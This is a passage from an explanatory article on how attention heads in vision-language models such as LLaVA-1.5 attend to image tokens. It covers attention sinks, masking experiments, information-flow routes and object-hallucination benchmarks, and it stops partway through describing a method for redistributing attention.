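# Attention heads that ground or neglect image tokens in vision-language models

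## How a vision-language model reads an image and how attention is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A vision encoder and a projector convert each image into vectors, which sit in the input sequence alongside the text. The model uses the image through attention, which lets each position in the sequence read information from earlier positions. Every layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel. A few focus on the object under discussion, while many others give the image little weight or focus on patches of blank wall or sky. These models sometimes name objects that are not in the image, an error known as object hallucination, and researchers disagree about how much of it the behaviour of these heads explains.

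### From picture to image tokens

Many of the studies analyze LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It uses a small two-layer network, the projector, to connect CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to the language model Vicuna.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog on a lawn and asks what animal it is. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) describes a system that crops the photo to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. Patches can exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for the dog's ear also carries some information about the rest of the scene. The projector then maps each vector into the space that the language model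 uses for words, producing the image tokens. When they leave the projector, these tokens don't decode to anything meaningful in the vocabulary.

The language model receives system instructions first, then the 576 image tokens, then the question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this sequence passes through 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, 2026). The label L14 H24 means head 24 of layer 14. The vision encoder is a separate network with 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) and its own attention heads, but the heads discussed here are always the language model's.

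A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Since the image precedes the question, image tokens cannot attend to the question, and, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, their vectors depend only on the image. The dog's patches have the same vectors whether the user asks about the dog or the grass. The model can therefore select relevant patches only at the text positions, when the heads there attend to the image.

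### Attention weights, maps and mass

A head uses learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The weight that a reading position gives to position j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

where q is the query of the reading position, kⱼ is the key at position j, d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, and the sum runs over every position that the mask leaves open. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so one token can gain only what others lose.

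The query position is the text position whose attention weights a researcher reads, and studies choose it differently. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last text token, reasoning that it summarizes the whole sentence. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, average over all text tokens. Sandhu and colleagues read the weights at each step while the model writes a caption. The same head can give the image high weight under one of these choices and low weight under another, so figures from two papers are comparable only when the query positions match.

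Arranging the 576 image weights in their 24-by-24 grid gives an attention map, which a researcher can lay over the photo. The map is informative only if each image token still holds information about its own patch after the encoder has mixed information between patches. Neo and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing chosen tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. When they replaced the tokens over an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 on average, LLaVA-1.5's success at naming the object in a description fell by 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens lowered it by 2%, so most of the information about an object stays in the tokens at its location.

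Adding up the 576 weights gives the image attention mass. An invented example for the dog photo shows how the measure works and what it hides. Say the prompt contains 40 tokens besides the image, one of them the start token that opens every sequence, and one head, read at the last token, divides its weight like this:

| Tokens | Total weight | Length of each transformed value vector | Weight × length |
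|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| One patch of plain lawn | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Nine patches on the dog | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |
| The other 566 patches | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The other 39 text tokens | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

The image attention mass is 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.25. Attention spread evenly over all 616 positions would give the image 0.94, so by that measure the head neglects the image. Most of the 0.25 goes to a single patch of grass. Patches that draw high weight whatever the text is about are called visual sink tokens. The mass alone cannot distinguish this head from one that puts the full 0.25 on the dog.

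### Why a high weight need not mean a large effect

The last two columns of the table concern what each token adds to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote that output as a sum over tokens of aⱼ f(xⱼ), where aⱼ is the token's attention weight and f(xⱼ) is its vector after passing through the head's value and output matrices. The length, or norm, of this product, ‖aⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, is the token's attention contribution. In the example, the lawn patch has more weight than all nine dog patches together, but the dog patches can contribute up to twelve times as much. They contribute less than that if their vectors point in different directions, because the vectors then partly cancel when the head sums them.

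Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, an earlier text-only model, on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator marker between paragraphs drew very large weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were highest (a rank correlation of −0.69). They interpret this to mean that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing to collect. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, later applied the same norm to image tokens and found a similar mismatch between weight and contribution at visual sink tokens.

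Much of the literature treats a head's attention weight as a measure of its influence. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), for example, measures a visual attention ratio for each generated word and interprets a higher ratio as a greater contribution from the image. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption directly. They had ten models name the main object in COCO photos, using 200 photos that each model got right. They blocked many different groups of heads from attending to the image, recorded the correct word's score (its logit) each time, and fitted a linear regression with one coefficient per head. The coefficients showed no significant correlation with the heads' image attention weights. In the LLaVA family, heads in the early layers had high weights but almost no importance.

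That comparison averaged attention weights over all text tokens, but the same paper shows that the question words receive no significant image information in this task. Nearly all of it goes to the last few tokens before the answer, so weights from those positions alone might have tracked importance better. The result also covers only one-word object naming, and longer answers could differ. Still, it is a good reason not to rank heads by image attention mass alone. Attention weight was a better guide to which image tokens matter than to which heads do, with a correlation of 0.70 for tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

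### Masking, steering and the logit lens

Researchers usually test whether a model needs a connection between two positions by masking it. They set the score between the positions to minus infinity before the exponential, which makes the attention weight zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. Neo and colleagues used masking on 100 questions about objects. Stopping the last prompt token from reading the object's patches and their neighbours had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but cut performance to 82% of normal in layers 15 to 24. Blocking it at every layer still left performance at 67%. A possible explanation from Kim and colleagues is that the tokens just before the last one, which spell out the assistant's role, also collect image information, so the last token can still get that information from them.

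Masking can lower performance simply because the input is unfamiliar, since the model may never have seen a weight of zero in training. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the image's keys and values with averages. Masking one head at a time also tends to reveal very little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads make up for the missing one. Researchers who mask a group of heads instead need a comparison group, since removing any 30 heads may do some damage and heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. The standard control is a layer-matched random set, with the same number of heads from each layer as the masked group.

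In steering, the researcher forces chosen heads to attend to a chosen region and checks whether the answer changes to match. If the model starts describing that region, this is stronger evidence of what the heads do than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues use a milder, related method that moves 60% of the attention weight on sink tokens to the other image tokens, in proportion to the weight those tokens already had. This raised benchmark scores a little when applied to selected heads, but left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer at all when applied to every head.

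The logit lens is used to examine the content of a token's vector rather than the token's connections to other tokens. A language model normally uses its output matrix only to turn the final layer's vector into scores for words. The logit lens applies that matrix to vectors from earlier layers. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, image tokens on a plate decode to nothing useful in early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. On large objects in LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues found that only 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the right class name in the best layer for each image. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% did. A correct word shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A wrong word is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the matrix wasn't trained to read intermediate layers.

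### Datasets and scores

Nearly all of this work relies on COCO, a collection of 328,000 photos of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues released with *Microsoft COCO* (2014). Crowd workers outlined 2.5 million individual objects from 91 categories in these photos.

RefCOCO adds short descriptions of particular objects to COCO photos. The descriptions come from a two-player game in which one player describes an outlined object and the other has to click on it (*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*, 2016). The dataset has 142,209 descriptions of 50,000 objects. Every photo contains at least two objects of the same category, so a head that attends to every giraffe will not do well on "giraffe on left". In a companion set, RefCOCO+, players were not allowed to use location words.

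Kang and colleagues use such data to find localization heads, the few whose attention marks the referred object. They turn each head's attention map into a yes-or-no mask and compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true outline, which is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. If the mask covers 12 patches, the object covers 10 and they share 6, the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. Researchers commonly count a localization as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, as *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020) does in its comparisons.

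CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, is the oldest of the common hallucination scores. It looks for 80 COCO object types in a caption, using a synonym list that maps "player" to "person", for instance. An object counts as real if it appears in the photo's annotated object outlines or in captions that people wrote for the photo. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. In one of the paper's examples, the caption describes a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the photo has no bench. One of the three object mentions is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1.

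CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions, so it falls when captions mention fewer objects. CHAIRs falls because each mention is another chance for an error. If each mention has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with three mentions contains an error 27% of the time and a caption with eight 57% of the time. In practice CHAIRi also rises with length, which suggests that later mentions are more likely to be wrong. When Sandhu and colleagues raised the limit on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions from 64 to 128 tokens, using the same model and the same 400 photos, CHAIRs rose from 0.28 to 0.51 and CHAIRi from 0.11 to 0.18. A method that shortens captions can therefore appear to reduce hallucination, and its CHAIR scores mean little without caption length and recall, the share of the real objects that the captions mention.

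Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) partly to get round this. POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random (the "random" setting), from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photo ("adversarial"). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual setup as 500 photos per dataset, with six questions per photo in each setting. Giving shorter answers can't improve a model's POPE results, but answering yes too often can raise its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The original LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the random-setting questions and was right only 54% of the time,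 yet its F1 score was 69.

A model can also look much better on one score than on the other. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached F1 scores of 84 to 87 on POPE in the evaluation by Liu and colleagues. In the main test by Sandhu and colleagues, 37% of the model's detailed photo captions named at least one object that wasn't in the photo.

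## How much attention image tokens receive from layer to layer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of image attention while trying to reduce the computation that vision-language models need. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B respond to 1,000 prompts with images and recorded how each layer divided its attention for every token the model wrote. Image tokens made up 64% of the input. In the first two layers, an average image token received half as much attention as an average token of the system prompt, the instructions that open every conversation. In the other 30 layers, it received 0.21% as much, and the system prompt received 85% of all attention.

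If image tokens matter so little after layer 2, the model should be able to do without many of them. Chen and colleagues built FastV on this idea. It ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, then deletes the lowest-ranked ones so that later layers don't process them. The table gives the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B with deletion after layer 2. The Nocaps and Flickr30k scores measure how similar the model's captions are to captions written by people, and the A-OKVQA and MMMU scores measure accuracy in answering questions.

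| Image tokens deleted | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |

Deleting half of the 576 image tokens cut computation by 45% and lowered the average score by a tenth of a point. But every later layer could still read the remaining 288, and neighbouring patches hold similar information. When Chen and colleagues deleted half the tokens at random, in a retrained copy of the model, the scores were only slightly lower than with FastV's ranking: 78.2 against 78.4 on A-OKVQA and 99.5 against 100.1 on Nocaps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that patches are redundant, but weak evidence that later layers have no use for the image. Deleting 90% of the tokens made captions much worse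 but did not lower the MMMU score, which suggests that the model was already getting little from the images on that benchmark.

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) stopped processing image tokens at different depths and found that this worsened answers of several tokens more than one-token answers.

### Total attention and attention per token

Chen and colleagues report the total attention that a group of tokens receives and the average per token, and the two can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented example, in which one query position divides its attention over 640 tokens:

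| Tokens | Number | Total attention | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 40 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| Image | 576 | 0.48 | 0.0008 |
| Question | 24 | 0.12 | 0.0050 |

In this table, the image receives the most attention in total but the least per token, about a twelfth of the system prompt's average. The image's average also depends on how many tokens the model divides it into. If there were 2,304 image tokens instead of 576 and the total stayed at 0.48, the average would fall to a quarter of its value.

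Like the image attention mass, an average doesn't show whether a few tokens hold most of the weight. Nine patches on a dog could each have a weight of 0.04, four times the system prompt's average. Within the system prompt, a few tokens at the start may also hold most of the weight. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted parts of the system prompt. Deleting tokens by FastV's ranking lowered the Nocaps score to 89.2, while deleting the first half of the prompt lowered it to 17.5. Part of the 472-fold gap between system tokens and image tokens therefore probably reflects the special role of the opening tokens, which also attract weight in text-only models.

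But the total was low in this measurement too. The system prompt received 85% of attention, leaving 15% for the image, the question and the text written so far combined.

### Object words and other words

Those figures are averages over every token the model generated, including "the", "is" and full stops. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the words that name objects from the rest. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 randomly chosen COCO photos and tracked each word's attention through the 32 layers.

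Object words went through four stages. In layers 1 and 2 they attended strongly to both image and text. In layers 3 to 19 text dominated and image attention was fairly low. In layers 20 to 27 image attention rose until it exceeded attention to text, and it concentrated on particular regions. It fell again in layers 28 to 32, where Wang and colleagues think the model is mainly putting the sentence together. The other words hardly attended to the image after the first two layers. The contrast is sharp enough that Wang and colleagues use image attention in layers 20 to 27 to pick out object words automatically. (Hallucinated objects show the same rise as real ones.)

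Averaging over all words can hide a rise like this. Suppose that in some layer the image receives 0.50 of the attention from object words and 0.04 of the attention from other words, and that one word in eight names an object. The average is then just under 0.10, which alone would suggest that the layer makes little use of the image. Whether deep layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend to the image depends on the word and the layer.

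InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, shows a similar dip and recovery at different depths. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had it describe 80 COCO photos. Averaged over all generated tokens, image attention was high in layers 0 to 5, dropped sharply, and recovered moderately in layers 20 to 40. The recovery spans about a quarter of the network and lies in its first half, whereas the peak in LLaVA-1.5-7B is in the second half, so neither layer numbers nor relative depths carry over from one model to another.

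Kaduri and colleagues also checked where in the image the attention went. For 231 objects that the model mentioned, attention from the words naming the object peaked within one patch of the object's outline nearly 73% of the time in the middle layers.

In the last layers, attention to the image may become less focused as well as weaker. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, read attention maps from the last prompt token of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 COCO photos. In the middle layers, the heads that attended most to the image focused on the relevant region. Towards the end of the network, the maps increasingly resembled those of layer-1 heads that give the image little weight and spread it over uninformative background. Yang and colleagues interpret this as noise from early layers overwriting visual evidence. Their correlations show that the maps become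 similar, but attention maps cannot show whether the model's computation still requires information from the image at that stage.

### Two readings of low late attention

A model that no longer attends to the image may be neglecting it, or may already have extracted the information it needs. Every text position after the image can attend to image tokens at every layer and store the resulting information in its own vector. If a user asks which animal is on the lawn, the position of "animal" may hold information about the dog in the image by the middle of the network. The last prompt token can then get the answer from that position, with almost no attention to the image.

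Chen and colleagues suggested that a few text tokens gather image information in the early layers and that later layers draw on those tokens. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this. It splits the information behind a prediction into a part that only the image supplies, a part that only language supplies and a part that requires both. Across six tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only part shrank over the layers and the language-only part rose steeply near the end.

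Masking attention to the image can help distinguish the two readings. If text positions hold the image content, performance should drop little when the last token can't attend to the image, but a lot when the question words can't.

### Blocking the routes from image to answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this test on four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about everyday photos, with about 920 questions per type, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked one connection at a time over a window of nine layers, moved the window through the network and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

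In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the last position to the image had a negligible effect on most question types. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the question words to the image lowered it most, by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4, with another drop of about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

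Zhang and colleagues then blocked only some of the patches. The early loss came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the later loss came mainly from blocking patches showing those objects. They conclude that information about the whole scene reaches the question words first, followed by information about the relevant objects. By about halfway through the network, the logit lens already decoded the correct answer at the last position, in lower case. Later layers mostly capitalized it. If the answer is settled by then, low attention to image tokens in the final layers doesn't show that the model neglects the image.

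Neo and colleagues got a different result with LLaVA-1.5. Blocking the last token's attention to the object's patches did the most harm in layers 15 to 24, which suggests that the model reads the image directly late in the network. Blocking its attention to all the other patches mattered mainly in the first ten layers, where performance fell to 88% of normal. Blocking the flow of information into the bottom row of image tokens changed nothing, which is evidence against the theory that the model summarizes the image there.

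The disagreement looks smaller given that the two studies used different tasks. Neo and colleagues asked for the name of an object and supplied "It is a" as the start of the answer. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions required a comparison or a spatial relation, and three of their six question types listed the possible answers.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the task makes the difference, with a method that does not remove any connection. They ran a model on two images with the same question, say a dog and a cat. They copied the vectors at the text positions from the cat run into the dog run, at every layer, and left the image tokens alone. If the model now answers "cat", it normally takes the answer from the text positions. If it still answers "dog", it reads the image directly. They also ran ordinary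 blocking experiments. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photos:

| Task | Answers that followed the text positions | Accuracy change, last token blocked from image | Accuracy change, text tokens blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 91% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the photo | 90% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

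The model reads the image directly to name objects, as Neo and colleagues also found, and goes through the text positions for spatial relations, as Zhang and colleagues also found. The route can also change within a task. To find an object's position, the model read the image directly when the pictures were simple coloured shapes and used the text positions when they were real photos. Giving the model a list of possible answers made it rely more on the text positions to name objects.

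The naming row shows a limitation of masking in general. The model normally reads the object directly from the image, yet blocking that route does not hurt its performance, evidently because the text positions hold a second copy of the information. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the photo with random noise while keeping the text vectors from the original run. The model still named 82% of the objects correctly. A blocking experiment therefore shows what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it usually does. The near-zero effect that Zhang and colleagues found for the direct route does not prove that their models never used it.

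The same caution applies to *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), which extended the test to video with sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, stopping the question tokens from attending to both sound and picture in the middle layers caused large losses on every task, while stopping the last token from attending to them caused almost none.

All these tests involve very short answers, but Kaduri and colleagues studied whole descriptions. In InternVL2-76B, the words of the request "describe the image" were under 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention. That would be odd for such a generic phrase unless those positions held information about the image. They then blocked all generated tokens from attending to the image, so that only the request could pass visual information on. They gave the new description an F1 score, using another language model to compare its objects with those in the original.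 The comparison was inconsistent, so even harmless changes scored only about 0.8.

With the image blocked, the score was 0.4. The model's description still included the main objects and some of their positions, but it lost some details and contained false ones. It gave a marine's white cap as black and omitted a bagel under a pigeon. When the generated tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the score returned to roughly the normal level. Blocking from layer 40 onwards did almost no harm. So InternVL2-76B keeps an outline of the scene in the text and takes the details from the image in its middle layers.

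Blocking the request tokens from attending to the image lowered the score to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every patch. The model repeatedly apologized or wrote that it could not see images. Missing information alone does not easily explain these responses. The blocking may have put the model in a state similar to the one it is in when a conversation has no image.

Together, these experiments are evidence against neglect as a general explanation of low attention in late layers. They also raise a problem for methods that increase the last token's attention to the image. Salazar and colleagues point out that these methods act on the wrong route in tasks where the answer comes through the text.

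### Long answers and reasoning chains

In LLaVA-1.5, the image's share of attention falls progressively as the model writes its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this on 300 COCO photos in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*.

Part of this decline occurs because the number of image tokens is fixed while the text keeps growing, which *Look on Demand* (2026) describes as dilution. Suppose a prompt has 576 image tokens and 64 others, and every token gets the same attention score before the softmax. The image's share of attention is 0.90 at the start, 0.78 after 100 generated tokens and 0.35 after 1,000, even though image tokens score the same relative to text throughout.

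Comparing attention scores before the exponential avoids the problem. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) compared these scores for reasoning in text, varying the distance between an important intermediate result and the answer. The scores still fell steadily as the distance grew, so dilution does not fully explain the drop in attention. The same may happen to image tokens, which also get further away as an answer grows, but the experiment did not include them.

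Reasoning chains, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can run much longer than captions. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found on two datasets that average image attention was low and kept falling during the chain, while attention to the model's own earlier text grew. The highest image attention in any layer or head also fell. This matters because the average could fall even if a few heads kept attending to the image.

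*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found a similar steady decline in image attention on four benchmarks, but only after a peak within the first few tens of generated tokens. Larger models tended to reach higher peaks. Dilution alone would produce a decline from the first token, so the early peak must have another cause, perhaps that models often describe the picture before reasoning about it.

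The decline isn't universal. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), smaller models attended to the image intermittently while reasoning and strongly while writing the final answer. Larger models divided their image attention more evenly between reasoning and answering. Models that attended to the image mainly while answering tended to reason less well, though this is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways.

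A model can still need the image even when it attends to it less during a long reasoning chain. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* found that reasoning chains depend on continued processing of the image tokens, since each new step can require visual information again.

### Dispersed attention under reasoning prompts

Attention can also move to the wrong part of the image while the image's total attention stays the same. Peng, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), using 1,450 questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photos, such as signs and labels. For each head, they divided the average attention weight on the patches needed for the answer by the average weight on all image patches. A value of 4 means that the relevant patches get, on average, four times as much attention as the average image patch. Since both averages cover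 only image patches, extra text does not lower the ratio by drawing attention away from the image as a whole.

Seven models received three kinds of prompt, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or attention to the relevant region. The ratio was lowest with the reasoning prompt and highest with the region prompt. Direct answers were more accurate than those reached by step-by-step reasoning, and within each model the ratio was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers followed descriptions that were mostly accurate but focused on irrelevant parts of the photo.

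Peng and colleagues measured the ratio at the final token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They found that the request to reason changes where the model attends at the outset. They describe this as a loss of focus during reasoning, but the measurement can't show whether attention spreads further as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

A masking test on newer models shows that the image is still essential under such prompts. In every layer, Peng and colleagues set attention to image tokens to zero during reasoning in about a third of the heads, favouring those with high and spatially concentrated image attention. Accuracy on TextVQA fell from 90% to 42% in Qwen3-VL-30B and from 87% to 41% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Masking the same number of random heads per layer lowered accuracy by less than two points in the larger model and did not lower it in the smaller one.

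If dispersion were the main reason for the errors, moving attention back to the relevant region should fix many of them. Peng and colleagues tried this by increasing the selected heads' weights on patches identified as relevant from the model's own attention. Across four Qwen models and three other benchmarks, accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by two points or less in nine of those ten. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations, where accuracy rose from 67% to 74%. The method's estimate of the relevant region is imperfect, so a better one might achieve more. On this evidence, dispersed attention accounts for only a small part of these models' errors.

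## Visual attention sinks: image patches that draw attention without informing the answer

Some of the attention that misses the relevant part of a photo goes to the same few patches whatever the text is about. In March 2025, Kang and colleagues named this pattern the visual attention sink in *See What You Are Told* and traced it to the patches' own vectors. In their attention maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the word "banana" in the question "Is there a banana in the image?" attends to the banana and also to unrelated patches. In another photo, "knife" and "cup" attend to different objects but share the same irrelevant patches. Even the question mark and the words of the model's answer attend to such patches.

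The pattern can be more extreme in newer models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*) tested ten of these models on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photos, and found strong sinks in seven. At the layer where Qwen3-VL-8B's sinks were strongest, about four of its 3,300 image tokens received 66% of the image attention. Replacing the question with a generic prompt hardly changed which patches were sinks. Of the patches that were sinks under at least one prompt, 73% to 92% were sinks under both.

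Sinks lie mostly in the background, but so do most patches. Kang and colleagues checked this for LLaVA-1.5-7B using object outlines from two photo collections, counting everything except the main object as background. In Pascal VOC, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A sink is therefore roughly half to two thirds as likely as an average patch to lie on the main object, which is a clear tendency but far too weak to identify sinks by their position.

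### Massive activations and the sink score

Since the patches stay the same when the word changes, Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the patches' vectors. They drew on earlier work on text-only models, where the start token also draws heavy attention regardless of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the vectors of such tokens contain a few enormous values, which they called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model descends, a typical entry in a token's vector has a magnitude of about 0.2, while entries 1415 and 2533 of the start token's vector reach about 2,600 and 1,500. The first full stop or newline has massive activations in the same two entries. These activations appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. From layer 3 onwards, attention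 concentrates on the tokens that have them.

Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533 too, while relevant patches do not. They turned this into a sink score:

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √((1/D) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters a layer, D is the number of entries, and the maximum is taken over the sink dimensions only. The denominator is the root mean square of all the entries, so the score compares the largest sink-dimension value with the typical size of an entry. A vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 entries, so the score can be at most 64, which it reaches when a sink dimension holds the only nonzero entry. At a score of 50, one entry accounts for 61% of the vector's squared length. In an example from the paper, a relevant patch scored 5.8, while the start token and a sink patch both scored above 50.

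The threshold is a score of 20, at which one entry accounts for about 10% of the squared length. Kang and colleagues chose it after plotting scores against attention weights for 100 questions from MME, a broad benchmark of perception and reasoning. The image tokens with high weights formed two separate groups, one with low scores and one with high scores, and 20 lies between them. Some tokens above the threshold draw little attention, but the definition still counts them as sinks.

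Each language model has its own sink dimensions. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 3584 in InternVL2-8B. In all three models, the visual sink tokens have the same sink dimensions as the start token.

### Whether the model needs its sinks

Kang and colleagues masked the attention from text tokens to visual sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in an image. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped considerably when they instead masked attention to the same number of random image tokens in each layer.

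The comparison with random tokens is shaky. Kang and colleagues point out that they drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same. The drop in the random condition is also surprisingly large, given that Neo and colleagues found a loss of only 2% when they replaced 40 random image tokens.

There is stronger evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B can do without its sinks. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) deleted the sink tokens before they entered the language model. This avoids masking, which sets attention weights to zero in a way the model is not used to. The average score across general, text-reading, vision-centric and hallucination benchmarks stayed at 52.7. The attention that the sinks had drawn moved to sink tokens in the system prompt.

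Sinks matter so little because they contribute little to the attention output. Kang and colleagues found that sinks' contributions were much smaller on average than those of other image tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in four newer models. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they took 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. In these models, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical patch's. It also points in nearly the same direction as the start token's value vector, so it mostly adds what the start token already supplies.

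Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent positions, and in these tests the question was too far from the start token to attend to it. A few image tokens acted as sinks instead. Their value vectors were of ordinary length, and they supplied most of the attention output in those layers. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the sinks' contribution in the smallest Gemma-4 model, the remaining output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the original. Whether a model can do without its sinks therefore has to be tested for each model family.

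### Using sinks to classify heads

Since a sink can account for most of a head's image attention mass, Kang and colleagues select heads in two steps. They first discard every head that gives the image less than 0.2 of its attention. For the rest they compute the visual non-sink ratio:

r = attention on non-sink image tokens / attention on all image tokens

Heads with a ratio at or above a threshold ρ count as image-centric. The threshold is 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, 0.8 for general ones and 0.9 for tests of detailed visual understanding. The head in the earlier dog example gave the image 0.25 of its attention, of which 0.15 went to a patch of plain lawn. It passes the first step, but its ratio is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, below all three thresholds.

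The selection is repeated for every text token, so a head can be image-centric for one word and not for the next. When LLaVA-1.5-7B names the brand in a Subway advertisement, "Sub" has more image-centric heads than "in", which the model can predict from the question alone.

Kang and colleagues tested the classification by blocking image-centric heads from attending to the image. POPE performance fell further than when they blocked random heads. That result was likely whether or not the classification was sound, since every image-centric head gives the image at least a fifth of its attention and many random heads give it less. When they blocked all the other heads instead, performance stayed fairly stable. This is a better test of the ratio because those heads include some that attend heavily to the image but mostly to sinks.

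Zhang and colleagues found supporting evidence in newer models. The relevant object covers only about 0.3% of a V* photo, so a head that puts 80% of its image attention on sinks could still give the object about 50 times the weight of an average patch, but such heads gave it only a tenth of the average. Heads that put less than half of their image attention on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times the average. Sinks and relevant objects thus tend to draw attention from different heads.

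A head with a high ratio can still attend to the wrong place. For example, a head that puts all its image attention on the wrong object has a ratio of 1.

### Redistributing the attention

Kang and colleagues reasoned that attention on sinks is a surplus that the model could put to better use. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), requires no training and changes the weights of image-centric heads in every layer but the last. For each text token, it works as follows:

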